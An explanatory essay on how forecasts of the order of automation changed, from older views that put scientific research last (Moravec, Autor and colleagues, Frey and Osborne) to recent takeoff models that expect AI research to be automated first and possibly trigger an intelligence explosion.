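# From expecting research to be automated last to expecting it first

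## What an order of automation is and why takeoff forecasts depend on one

For decades, influential accounts of automation put creative and scientific work among the last things machines would take over. Since 2022, most models of how AI might overtake human work have assumed nearly the reverse, with AI research automated early, beginning with its programming, and most other jobs later. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write that AI research and development "may well be automated before most other work". The paper's authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and people from OpenAI and Anthropic.

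An order of automation is the sequence in which machines become able to do different kinds of work. It doesn't include dates, so two forecasters can agree that machines will write software before they run hospitals and still differ by thirty years over when either happens.

AI R&D is the work of improving AI systems: having ideas, writing code, running experiments, analysing results and designing chips. The research-first view is that machines will do most of this work before they do most other work in the economy. The economy-first view is that many ordinary jobs will be automated before research jobs, or at the same time. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of human cognitive work to doing all of it and more. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, measured takeoff from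 the point when AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to the point when it could do all of them.

### Three things people call research

In this debate, "research" sometimes means AI research and sometimes means science in general, including chemistry, medicine and history. A claim that machines will soon do AI research gives little reason to expect the same in other fields, because much of science has to wait for results from outside the computer. An AI agent working on AI can test a change and quickly learn whether it helped. In biology, as Chan, Winter and colleagues point out, progress may have to rely on feedback that is slower, noisier or more expensive.

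More often the word means AI research alone. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes its stages. Researchers come up with ideas and decide which to prioritise. They design experiments, which includes writing and debugging code and collecting or generating data. They run the experiments, which for a large training run can mean spreading the job over many machines, watching for signs of failure and intervening during the run. Then they analyse the results, which suggest the next ideas.

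People who talk about automating AI research sometimes mean only the software engineering inside it. There is more evidence about this part than about the others, so progress in coding can be mistaken for progress in AI research as a whole. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that the available benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and provide much less evidence about generating and prioritising ideas.

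Chan, Winter and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic that are consistent with the company having automated its coding well ahead of its research. AI systems wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026. By August, AI was completing 26% of its R&D work with only high-level human supervision. Both figures are self-reported, and they measure different things, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless.

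Even coding may be too coarse a category. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) expects AI to help most where answers are easy to check, as in making a trained model run faster, and less where they are hard to check, as in designing a new model architecture. The paper shows that progress could therefore speed up and then stall. Suppose two necessary processes each use half of the computation. Cutting one process's computation to zero would double overall efficiency, but no further gain could come from that process. The paper also lists many parts of mathematics as easy to verify, so some sciences could well be automated before AI research is.

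### Tasks, whole jobs and actual use

Automation also comes in degrees. Chan, Padarath and colleagues describe a range from a researcher using AI to suggest hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers carrying out the entire pipeline. The tasks can change along the way. People who used to write the experiments may end up verifying that machines designed and ran them correctly, which would change the list of tasks used to measure "full" automation.

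How much do the leftover human tasks matter? Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, treats AI research as a continuum of tasks that complement one another, so that an abundance of code cannot fully make up for a shortage of good ideas. Let *L* be the number of human researchers and *α* the share of tasks that AI can do. Even with unlimited AI labour, research output in this model cannot exceed

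*L* × (1 − *α*)^(−1/(1−*σ*))

where *σ*, a number between 0 and 1, measures how easily output on one task substitutes for output on another. Take *σ* = 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses in calibrating the model. With half the tasks automated, the ceiling is then about six times what the humans could produce alone. With 90% automated it is about 370 times. These are upper limits, and the model leaves out the computing power that experiments themselves consume, so it would be a mistake to read them as predicted speed-ups. But they show how differently "AI does half of AI research" and "AI does nearly all of it" bear on the pace of progress.

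Earlier papers mostly assumed full automation from the start. In Tadepalli's model, the automated share approaches 100% but never reaches it. Progress can still accelerate indefinitely if the share rises fast enough and better software yields enough additional AI labour from a given stock of chips. This indefinite acceleration occurred in 49% of simulations, which varied the uncertain inputs.

The wider economy has a similar bottleneck. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments about AI and growth, notes that when tasks complement one another, the last to be automated are worth substantially more than the earlier ones. A machine that can do 90% of tasks may therefore deliver much less than 90% of the value.

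This makes "first" ambiguous. Suppose a researcher and a bookkeeper each have ten tasks. AI can do nine of the researcher's tasks this year, but can't do the tenth for another twenty years. It can do none of the bookkeeper's tasks for four years, then all ten in the fifth. Ranking jobs by when AI can do their first tasks puts research first, while ranking them by when AI can do the whole job puts bookkeeping first by fifteen years. One forecaster could therefore say that AI automates research first, and another that it automates researchers late, and both would be right about this case.

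People may also keep doing work that machines could do. Cunningham and colleagues call R&D "automatable" when AI can, on its own and at equal cost, make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers. They add that people might still keep their research jobs because of regulation or because new technology spreads slowly. Davidson's "readily" requires more than ability, since automating the task must also be profitable and take less than a year of engineering and rearranging workflows. Part of a job can be hard to automate within those limits because its tasks depend on one another and the workplace is set up for one person who knows the full context.

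Davidson expects the delay between ability and use to be shorter in AI R&D than elsewhere, because there is less regulation and AI companies have stronger incentives to use their own systems. If that is right, research would come earlier in an order of *use* than in an order of *ability*. For example, machines might become able to do AI research and accountancy in the same year, but AI companies could be relying on machine researchers while accountants still had their jobs.

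### Why the order changes the forecast

AI R&D is unusual in any such ranking because its product is better AI. If machines take it over early, each improvement helps produce the next, and this can go on while most people's jobs are untouched. If they take it over late, AI progress still depends on human researchers while the rest of the economy changes.

Chan, Winter and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and that workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again. They estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate around 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes). On one benchmark of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's computing power could supply the equivalent of 20 million researchers,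 or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way, while frontier companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that AI systems will cost no more to run than today's and will have expert-level research ability, and the second assumption is the one in dispute.

An economy-first takeoff also has a feedback loop, but a longer one. More capable AI raises output, or just the revenue of the company selling it, and the money buys chips and data that make AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower. One reason is that a company can use improved software in its next round of research almost immediately, whereas better hardware typically has to wait years for factories and other construction.

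If the wider economy were automated first, people would see many occupations change before AI greatly sped up its own development. If AI research were automated first, the important change would happen inside a few companies, which use their newest systems internally before anyone else sees them. Employment statistics would then reflect the change late. Chan, Winter and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report on the automation of their own research for a similar reason.

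A forecast that research will be automated first does not specify how long the rest of the economy would lag. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the research loop to run, so AI could get rapidly better at improving algorithms without a matching acceleration in other work, for example because good training data for that work is scarce.

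Automating research early doesn't guarantee runaway progress either. The main obstacle is that ideas get harder to find. Whether research can overcome this is usually expressed as *r*, the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If research is fully automated, progress speeds up when *r* is above 1 and fades when it is below 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI, though the uncertainty range for two of them extends below 1. By Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation, self-sustaining acceleration requires each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite measure of what AI models can do, to raise the productivity of AI R&D by at least 15%. They estimate that the actual figure has been around 9% since the launch of coding agents, and is rising.

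### Good's argument, which needs no order

The classic statement of the loop doesn't include an order of automation. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of these activities, so the machine could design a better machine than people can, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's introductory *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* quotes almost all of the passage, including its closing claim that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make.

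Good's argument depends on the word "all". He starts from a machine that has already overtaken people at everything that takes thought, including law, medicine and machine design. It makes no difference to his argument whether machine design was overtaken first or last.

But this premise is much stronger than the next step requires. A machine could be bad at accountancy and every other activity except designing AI systems, and still design a better successor. With the weaker premise, the timing of the loop depends on where AI research falls in the order of automation, a question that Good's definition had made unnecessary.

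An earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), does contain a sequence of sorts. Good imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then that of a baby, then that of "the baby Newton". People would educate it, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Science would then develop explosively, and human scientists "might have to take a back seat". Good attributed unemployment to low-grade robots that the main machines had designed.

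The passage is only weak evidence of an early research-first forecast. Good's machine is generally intelligent before it does any research, and he didn't argue that scientists must be automated before manual workers. He also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he expected none. Below that ceiling, machines would translate languages and write uninspired music and poetry before they could do more than assist with science.

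Cunningham and colleagues dispute the last step of the 1965 argument. A better designer of machines need not set off an intelligence explosion if ideas become harder to find or something else limits the feedback loop. This objection applies wherever research falls in the order of automation.

### How people have tried to establish an order

Some writers have based an order on which abilities are easier to build into machines. The best-known example is Moravec's paradox, the observation that abstract reasoning is easier to automate than a small child's perception and movement. Economists have more often worked through lists of occupations, frequently using O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of jobs and the tasks and abilities each involves. Many of their studies give every occupation an "exposure" score for how much of its work a technology could do or speed up, but the score is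 not a forecast that the job will disappear. Surveys ask AI researchers when machines will be able to do various tasks and jobs, including the researchers' own, and the predicted dates give an order.

Takeoff models need more care because the modeller often assumes the order of automation. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation across the whole economy, treats work as a continuum of tasks. A curve links the share of tasks that AI can perform to effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. One parameter sets how much effective compute it takes to train AI for essentially every task, and another sets how far below that level automation begins to spread. Such a curve ranks tasks by the compute they require. It does not show which tasks are research, so a modeller who wants AI research to be automated early has to add that assumption and defend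 it.

For each case, we need to ask what exactly the author ranked, by what method, and where research fell in the order. An occupational study that scores chemists and a takeoff model that starts with automated coding can mean different things by "research", so they don't necessarily disagree.

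## Moravec's paradox, and what it did and did not say about research

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, ranked abilities rather than jobs. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he observed that it was comparatively easy to give computers "adult level performance on intelligence tests or playing checkers", but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. The AI researchers Rodney Brooks and Marvin Minsky made similar observations in the 1980s. Many early researchers had assumed that vision and common sense would soon follow logic and algebra, which programs could already do and people find hard.

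*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes how robots lagged behind programs that only reasoned. By 1965, computers were proving theorems in logic and geometry, solving calculus problems and playing checkers well. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers. The pure reasoning programs worked about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. The gap was still there twenty years later. Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized machines that played grandmaster chess if somebody typed in the moves, but a machine that could find and move ordinary chess pieces was still complex and unreliable.

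### Why reasoning should be easier to copy than seeing

Moravec explained the gap by evolution. People and their animal ancestors have depended on seeing and moving to survive for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has organised large parts of the brain to do both efficiently. Nobody admires these skills because everyone has them, and they feel effortless because the processing is mostly unconscious. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so selection has had little time to improve it. People are therefore poor reasoners by any absolute standard, but they didn't notice because they had nothing to compare themselves with until computers arrived.

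This makes reasoning the easier target for an engineer trying to match human performance. The argument requires only that people be bad at reasoning, as they are at long multiplication, not that reasoning be simple.

Moravec estimated that an average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow kinds of reasoning such as chess and theorem proving, and a million times less capable at perception and movement. He also considered common-sense knowledge and "intuitive and visual problem solving", which scientists use all the time, hard for computers. For example, a medical diagnosis program of the period might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle because it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles.

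Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, tried to measure the whole brain on one scale, in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. The human retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, so matching it should take about 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain should take about 100 million MIPS.

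Moravec then checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He thought Kasparov, and hardly anyone else, could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. At general-purpose calculation, people manage less than a millionth of a MIPS, which is less than one part in a hundred trillion of the brain's estimated capacity.

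In Moravec's account, a machine matches people at a task once it has as much computing power as the brain can bring to bear on that task. He gave no figure for research, but his numbers limit how early machines could match people at it. If scientists apply their brains to research as efficiently as Kasparov applied his to chess, machines would need a thirtieth of the computing power required for the hardest skills. With computing power doubling every year, the rate Moravec reported for the late 1990s, machines would match people at research only about five years before they matched them at everything else. If scientists use their brains more efficiently than Kasparov did, the lead would be shorter.

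In *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that conscious thought alone can produce novice performance, but that mastery draws on the hidden resources of the old, specialised parts of the brain, sometimes by mapping a problem onto a sensory intuition. A mathematician who solves a problem by picturing it in space would be an example. If expert research works like this, it depends partly on the parts of the brain that Moravec thought would be hardest to copy.

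### The landscape of human competence

In the 1998 paper, Moravec also compared the performance of computers to water slowly flooding a "landscape of human competence". Arithmetic and rote memorisation are in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess are in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are on the high peaks.

Moravec gave only loose dates for the flood. He wrote that it had begun to cover the lowlands half a century earlier, when computers drove out human calculators and record clerks, and had now reached the foothills. At that rate, it would cover the peaks "within another half century", or by about 2050. He expected the hardware sooner, with home computers reaching 100 million MIPS before 2030.

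Read literally, the landscape implies that much reasoning work would be automated before manual work. Machines would prove theorems long before they could cross a building site and use a screwdriver as a person does, so mathematicians' jobs would be at risk before plumbers' jobs. This idea has influenced later work on jobs, including Schaal's exposure index, which scores occupations by the logic of the paradox.

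Moravec's position is still far from the research-first view. His examples do not include science, programming or the design of machines, and the closest one is theorem proving. He was impressed by EQP, a program that ran for five weeks in 1996 and proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. The proof was certainly research, but the mathematician Herbert Robbins had supplied the conjecture, and thinking of conjectures worth proving is also research.

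The landscape also gives no reason to expect machines to do research before other desk work. Bookkeeping, tax law and physics are all recent inventions that people do with effort, so the evolutionary argument implies that all three should be easy to automate. Social interaction is on the peaks, which might delay jobs such as teaching and management, but plenty of office work requires no more of it than research does. The research-first view holds that AI research will be automated before most of this work, and the contrast between reasoning and moving doesn't support that prediction.

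### Moravec put scientists late

Moravec also published timetables for robots, which put research near the end. *The Universal Robot* gives dates for each generation of robots, and *Rise of the Robots*, published in Scientific American in 2008, matches the generations to computing power and to animals.

| Robot generation | Dates given in 1991 | Computing power given in 2008 | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
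| First | 2000–2010 | 20,000 MIPS, like a lizard | Simple chores, by following a fixed program |
| Second | 2010–2020 | 100,000 MIPS, like a mouse | Learning from reward and punishment |
| Third | 2020–2030 | 5 million MIPS, like a monkey | Rehearsing tasks in a simulated world |
| Fourth | 2030–2040 | 100 million MIPS, like a human | Abstract reasoning about the world |

In the 1991 version, the first robots clean bathrooms, cook meals and do light assembly. Machines "doing the research" appear only from 2050, in the stage after the fourth generation, when they can replace people in every essential task. By 2008 Moravec expected human-level robots by 2040, and expected that by 2050 cheap robot scientists would have discovered most of what science then knew. In both versions machines do housework decades before they do science, the opposite order from a literal reading of the landscape.

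Moravec was consistent, because he didn't think reasoning programs could do science on their own. In 1991 he explained that they worked from small amounts of clear, correct information that people had prepared, and that camera data was too voluminous and noisy for them. A robot would first need a simulator holding well-organised knowledge about its surroundings. Engineers could then add a reasoning program, which by that time should be "quite superhuman". His landscape ranks tasks, but his timetables rank something closer to whole workers, so a machine could excel at the part of research that looks like theorem proving for forty years before it became a researcher.

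Moravec was badly wrong about robots. He expected the first generation of general-purpose household robots by 2010, and they did not arrive. He had assumed that engineers would build intelligence from the bottom up, in the order animals evolved it, and would need a robot with a monkey's grasp of the physical world before they could build a machine that reasoned in general terms. Language models departed from this order by learning from text. His reason for expecting scientists to be automated late is therefore much weaker, although the asymmetry he started from largely holds.

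### Tegmark's tipping point

The physicist Max Tegmark brought Moravec's landscape to a new audience in *Life 3.0* (2017), drawing it as a picture in which elevation represents difficulty for computers and sea level represents what computers can do. He added a critical sea level that Moravec's passage lacks, at which machines become able to design AI. Until the water reaches that level, people improve the machines and it rises at the pace of human effort. After that, Tegmark wrote, machines can improve machines, potentially much faster, and the flood rapidly covers all the remaining land.

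In Moravec's version, the sea rises because hardware gets cheaper, and the pace does not depend on which skill goes under next. In Tegmark's, the pace changes when the sea reaches AI design. This is the loop Good described, except that Tegmark ties its start to one ability instead of all of them.

Readers can now draw a different lesson about research from the picture, partly because Tegmark's quotation of the passage leaves out a sentence. In that sentence, Moravec wrote that "We all live in the solid mountaintops" and that only a few people work each patch of the lower ground. The peaks are therefore what everybody can do, such as walking and talking, and specialists are further down. Without the sentence, a reader can easily take height for intellectual achievement and imagine scientists at the top, with the water far below them. Tegmark does warn against judging difficulty by how hard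 a task feels. He points out that multiplying 314,159 by 271,828 feels much harder than recognising a friend in a photo, yet computers could do the multiplication decades earlier.

The coastline had also changed by 2017, when Tegmark counted machines as "good or excellent" at image captioning, driving and transcribing speech, as well as at chess and theorem proving. The first three depend on perception, which Moravec had thought hardest for machines. AI design was still above water, among the tasks machines could not yet do well. Anyone looking at the landscape then could reasonably have concluded that machines would see, listen and drive before they designed other machines, and could easily have gone on to expect AI research to be automated last.

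Tegmark doesn't take that step in his text. If the flood speeds up once it reaches AI design and then covers the rest, some land must still be dry at that point. He doesn't specify how much, and that is the whole disagreement about order. If machines still can't do most jobs by then, his tipping point begins a research-first takeoff, but if only a few summits are left, machines have already taken over most of the economy.

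### Which skills did evolution improve?

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, thought Moravec's explanation was partly right but incomplete, because age alone can't make a skill hard to copy. Basic communication, for example, is very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do (Erdil, 2024, *Moravec's paradox and its implications*).

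He proposes that the hardest skills for AI are old, so natural selection has had time to improve them, and that doing them better greatly helped survival and reproduction, so selection kept improving them. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Communication is old, but being good at it brings little advantage in a species whose other members are bad at it. The general reasoning that sets people apart from chimpanzees is too new for selection to have improved it much.

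Erdil also takes a different view of what evolution gave the brain. The brain has around 100 trillion connections, which would take about 100 terabytes to store. He puts the human genome at about 400 megabytes, which is too small to specify each connection. Genes can specify at most the brain's general layout, some basic instincts and its learning method. He estimates that a brain performs between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations by the age of 30, and leading AI systems had already used more computation than that, and far more data. If people are still better at some tasks, the brain must have better algorithms for them. He expects to find those algorithms where selection was strong.

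Erdil therefore expects AI to master a task earlier if evolution did little to optimise people for it and if developers can train AI on much more data than a person sees in a lifetime. He expects early automation of the abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, "including AI research", along with software engineering, writing novels, composing music and large parts of senior management. He expects car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later because their work requires dexterity, not because they work in person, which pharmacists and teachers also do without needing much dexterity.

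Both parts of the rule suggest that software engineering will be automated early, since it is new and there is a huge amount of code to learn from. Research is just as new but has far less good data, so only the first part suggests early automation. Erdil calls the lack of data the only roadblock, and expects developers to get around it by paying people to produce data and by generating more of it artificially. He may be right, but data is half of his rule, which, applied evenly, puts coding first and research some way behind it.

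He also proposes predicting how early AI will manage a task from how much people differ at it. When natural selection has strongly optimised a skill, nearly everyone performs close to the best possible level, and the skill looks easy. Nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as their neighbour's, but one mathematician could easily be ten times as productive as another. A wide gap between the typical person and the best, after equal training, would suggest that AI will manage the task early, and by this test it would manage research very early.

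This is the weakest part of the argument. Researchers can differ tenfold for reasons that have nothing to do with natural selection, such as luck, good colleagues or having picked the right problem at 25. A large gap might even mean that the best researchers are doing something nobody knows how to teach, which would be a reason to expect trouble training a machine to do it. Erdil admits that the test doesn't always work well, treats it as one signal among many and describes the whole picture as speculative. Some of the argument's apparent success is also hindsight. He wrote in December 2024, when fluent chatbots were already familiar, that it was no surprise they had arrived before autonomous robots.

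His prediction covers only the abstract reasoning parts of research, so it is compatible with Epoch's argument that whole research jobs will be automated late.

### Has anyone tested the paradox?

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks the paradox is neither true nor useful. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* he argues that nobody has tested it. A proper test would take a sample of tasks, measure how hard each is for people and for AI, and look for a negative correlation, but it is hard to decide which tasks to include.

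Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as playing tic-tac-toe or judging how bright an image is. Many others seem to be hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or deciphering lost scripts. AI researchers find neither group interesting. They work on things that people do easily and machines can't yet do, like playing football, because these are good tests of progress. They also work on things that machines do well and people do badly, like searching the web, because these are useful. A sample containing only the last two groups must show a negative correlation between how hard tasks are for people and how hard they are for machines.

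This is a good objection to the paradox as a general law. It is a weaker objection to what Moravec wrote in 1988, which compared one set of abilities with another and made no claim about all possible tasks. An order of automation also concerns work that people already do, which excludes many of the tasks that nobody can do. Research is an exception because part of a researcher's job is to attempt things that nobody has managed. The effort people put into these attempts doesn't indicate whether the tasks will be easy for machines.

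Nobody has measured the heights in the landscape either. Tegmark listed stock picking among the things machines did well in 2017, while Narayanan lists predicting stock prices among the problems on which there has been essentially no progress. Each uses the example to support a general picture of what is hard for AI, but they can't both be right about stocks unless they mean quite different things.

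Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary story. When Moravec called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought", he had in mind programs like STRIPS, a 1970s system that worked out how to stack blocks. Such programs did well in closed domains, where the rules are few and fully specified, but failed in the real world. Reasoning about open-ended problems takes common sense, which is hard for machines according to the paradox. Narayanan suspects that a machine couldn't learn abstract reasoning as a separate skill, without the abilities that underlie it. In his view, AI reasoning good enough to replace human experts in law or scientific research is still "very much unsolved".

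Moravec partly agreed with this, as his late date for robot scientists shows. But recent systems have weakened the case for the conclusion. By Anthropic's own count, AI already completes about a quarter of the company's R&D work with only high-level supervision. That is far from replacing the experts, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that machines can reason only in closed domains like chess.

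Computer vision is the best evidence that tasks that are hard for AI can quickly become easy. Narayanan notes that people cited it as an example of the paradox until object recognition improved dramatically around 2012 and 2013. Researchers had worked out most of the underlying ideas in the 1980s, before *Mind Children* appeared, but had lacked suitable chips. Narayanan concludes that nobody should feel safe just because robotics is difficult today. Moravec could fairly reply that he had always expected computers to master perception once they were fast enough. Still, computer vision shows that machines can master a skill that is hundreds of millions of years old before they can do most jobs.

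The asymmetry has held up better than the explanation for it. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a Santa Fe Institute workshop report, described it as "surprisingly resilient" even after considerable progress in perception and mobility. The asymmetry is still a good reason to distrust the intuition behind many older forecasts, that machines will come last to whatever people find most intellectually demanding. The case for expecting science to be automated last rested mainly on that intuition.

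Narayanan's alternative is more useful than evolutionary age for judging how hard research is to automate. He suggests that AI reasoning may be limited by a lack of verifiers, meaning ways to check an answer quickly and accurately. A chess program can play millions of games and learn from every result, but nobody can give an AI system immediate, accurate marks on millions of legal arguments. A second limit is that some of the necessary knowledge does not exist yet, which holds back medical reasoning by people and machines alike.

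He offers this as a reason to doubt AI scientists, but it applies more strongly to some than to others. AI research and cancer research are equally recent in evolutionary terms, so by that measure they should be automated at about the same time. But they differ greatly in how quickly they provide feedback, as do the easily checked and hard-to-check parts of AI research.

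## Studies that scored occupations for automation, 2003 to 2025

Between 2003 and 2025, scientists moved from the safe end to the exposed end of economists' rankings of occupations. Only part of this move reflects a change of mind about research, because economists also changed what they were scoring.

### Tasks that nobody could write rules for

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, tried to explain why businesses that adopted computers also employed more graduates. They compared the computer with the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns by following instructions on punched cards. Computers were far faster, but they too only carried out stored instructions, so a programmer had to specify in advance what to do in every situation.

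The three economists called a task "routine" if somebody could write such instructions for it. Driving through city traffic, though an everyday activity, was non-routine in this sense because drivers can't state the rules they follow. The economists quoted the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "We can know more than we can tell".

Autor and colleagues then sorted work into four groups, according to whether it was routine and whether it was manual. They expected computers to replace people in calculation, record-keeping and repetitive assembly, but to make little difference to truck driving or cleaning. The remaining group was non-routine analytic and interactive work, and their first example of it was forming and testing hypotheses. They expected "strong complementarities" in this group, meaning that computers would make the people who do this work more productive.

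Their model expresses this in one equation:

*Q* = (*L*ᴿ + *C*)^(1−*β*) × (*L*ᴺ)^*β*

*Q* is output, *L*ᴿ is routine labour, *L*ᴺ is non-routine labour, *C* is computer capital and *β* is a number between 0 and 1. The model adds routine labour and computers together because either can replace the other. Non-routine labour is a separate input that computers can't supply. An extra unit of it adds *β* × ((*L*ᴿ + *C*)/*L*ᴺ)^(1−*β*) to output. This amount rises as computers get cheaper and firms buy more of them, so a researcher in this model, whose work is non-routine, can only gain from cheaper computing. If *β* is one half, quadrupling the routine input doubles the output from an extra hour of non-routine work.

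US job data from 1960 to 1998 fitted the prediction well. On a scale that puts the 1960 average at 50, non-routine analytic work rose to 59 by 1998, while routine cognitive work fell to 44. The shift was concentrated in the industries that adopted computers fastest. This is good evidence about the computers of that period, but it has little bearing on machines that can learn a task without anyone writing down the rules.

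Autor and colleagues wrote in 2003 that creative and problem-solving tasks "do not (yet)" lend themselves to computerisation. They noted that neural networks were under development but had so far played little part. In their account, research was safe from automation because of how people programmed computers at the time, and that could change.

### How Frey and Osborne scored 702 occupations

Within ten years, engineers had made progress on two of the 2003 paper's examples of non-routine work, driving in traffic and reading handwriting. Google announced in October 2010 that it had modified several Toyotas to drive themselves. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, both at Oxford, concluded that machines could learn a non-routine task given enough data about it. They therefore assumed that almost any task could be automated unless it involved one of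 three "engineering bottlenecks".

Frey and Osborne identified three bottlenecks to automation. The first was perception and manipulation, since robots had trouble identifying objects in cluttered rooms, handling irregular ones and recovering after they dropped something. The second was social intelligence, which people need for negotiation, persuasion and care. The third, creative intelligence, matters most for research because Frey and Osborne counted scientific theories among its products, along with poems, recipes and jokes.

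In "The Future of Employment" (2013), Frey and Osborne argued that a computer could produce something new without much difficulty. They thought it was harder to state what makes a new idea valuable clearly enough to put it in a program, especially as people disagree about value and change their minds. They therefore thought it unlikely that highly creative occupations would be automated in the coming decades.

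This argument fits fashion or comedy better than it fits some kinds of research. People may never agree on what makes a joke good, but they can measure whether a new training method gives a more accurate model for the same money. Frey and Osborne even cited a program that designed statistical models for data, a task they called the core creative task in statistics. They also wrote that computers do relatively well when people can measure success and readily evaluate it. By that standard, part of AI research should have looked like a promising target for automation. But they didn't score occupations on how easily people can check the results.

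The scoring began with a meeting of machine-learning researchers, who helped the two authors label 70 occupations by hand. They read each occupation's description and tasks in O\*NET and labelled it 1 if they judged that the best available equipment could do all of the tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not. They labelled only the occupations they felt most confident about. Cashiers, paralegals and taxi drivers got a 1, while surgeons, clergy and fashion designers got a 0. The only scientists in the set, physicists, zoologists and economists, also got a 0.

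Next, Frey and Osborne described all 702 occupations by nine O\*NET ratings that corresponded to the bottlenecks:

- For perception and manipulation, they used finger dexterity, manual dexterity and how often the job involves cramped spaces.
- For creative intelligence, they used originality and knowledge of the fine arts.
- For social intelligence, they used social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others.

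Most of these ratings measure how much of an ability a job demands. For example, screwing in a light bulb requires a low level of manual dexterity, while open-heart surgery requires a high level.

A statistical method called a Gaussian process classifier then extended the 70 labels to the other 632 occupations. It treats each occupation as a point in a nine-dimensional space, with one dimension for each rating, and assumes that occupations close together are about equally automatable. An unlabelled job's score therefore depends mostly on the labelled jobs it resembles. The formula *P* = 1/(1 + e^(−*f*)) converts the score *f* into a probability, so a score of 0 gives 50% and a score of −4.2 gives about 1.5%. If a job resembles none of the 70, its probability stays near 50%. The method also allows the effect of one rating to depend on another, so originality could matter a lot in jobs that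 need little dexterity and hardly at all in other jobs.

### The 47% and the two waves

The best-known result is Frey and Osborne's finding that 47% of US employment was in occupations with a probability of automation of at least 70%. They called these jobs "at risk" and thought they could be automated over "perhaps a decade or two". They did not try to estimate how many jobs would actually be automated, which they said would also depend on wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public acceptance.

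They suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline, with automation coming in two waves. The first would take most jobs in transport, logistics, office support and production, along with many in sales, services and construction. Progress would then slow to a "technological plateau" while engineers worked on perception and dexterity, gradually automating work such as maintenance and repair. Most managers, teachers, doctors, artists, engineers and scientists were in the second wave, which would require machines with creative and social intelligence. Until then, computers would help scientists, much as Autor and colleagues had expected.

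The appendix gives a probability for every occupation, including these:

| Occupation | Probability of computerisation |
|---|---|
| Medical scientists | 0.45% |
| Computer and information research scientists | 1.5% |
| Biochemists and biophysicists | 2.7% |
| Software developers, applications | 4.2% |
| Mathematicians | 4.7% |
| Chemists | 10% |
| Physicists | 10% |
| Software developers, systems software | 13% |
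| Economists | 43% |
| Computer programmers | 48% |
| Atmospheric and space scientists | 67% |
| Accountants and auditors | 94% |
| Bookkeeping clerks | 98% |

Computer and information research scientists, the closest category to AI researchers, rank 69th among the occupations least likely to be automated, level with chief executives and behind dentists, choreographers and recreational therapists. Research was therefore one of several kinds of work expected to be automated last. Economists and atmospheric scientists were rated much more likely to be automated than most other scientists.

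Programmers scored 48%, compared with 1.5% for the computer scientists. In the US classification, programmers mainly write and test code, while software developers also work out what the software should do and design it. The table thus contains an early version of the idea that machines would take over the coding in AI research before the rest of the work. Other research support jobs also scored higher than the research itself, with chemical technicians at 57%, social science research assistants at 65% and mathematical technicians at 99%.

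This timeline still places research far from first. Bookkeepers, accountants and truck drivers are all automated before programmers, and programmers long before the people who design the experiments. At an AI company, accounting would be automated decades before research.

The low figures for software developers also conflict with what Frey and Osborne wrote elsewhere in the same paper. Application developers scored 4.2%, slightly lower than mathematicians, but Frey and Osborne thought that even the work of software engineers "may soon largely be computerisable". They wrote that algorithms could already optimise design choices and detect bugs, and that with big databases of code they might eventually learn to write programs to a person's specification, much as language models later did.

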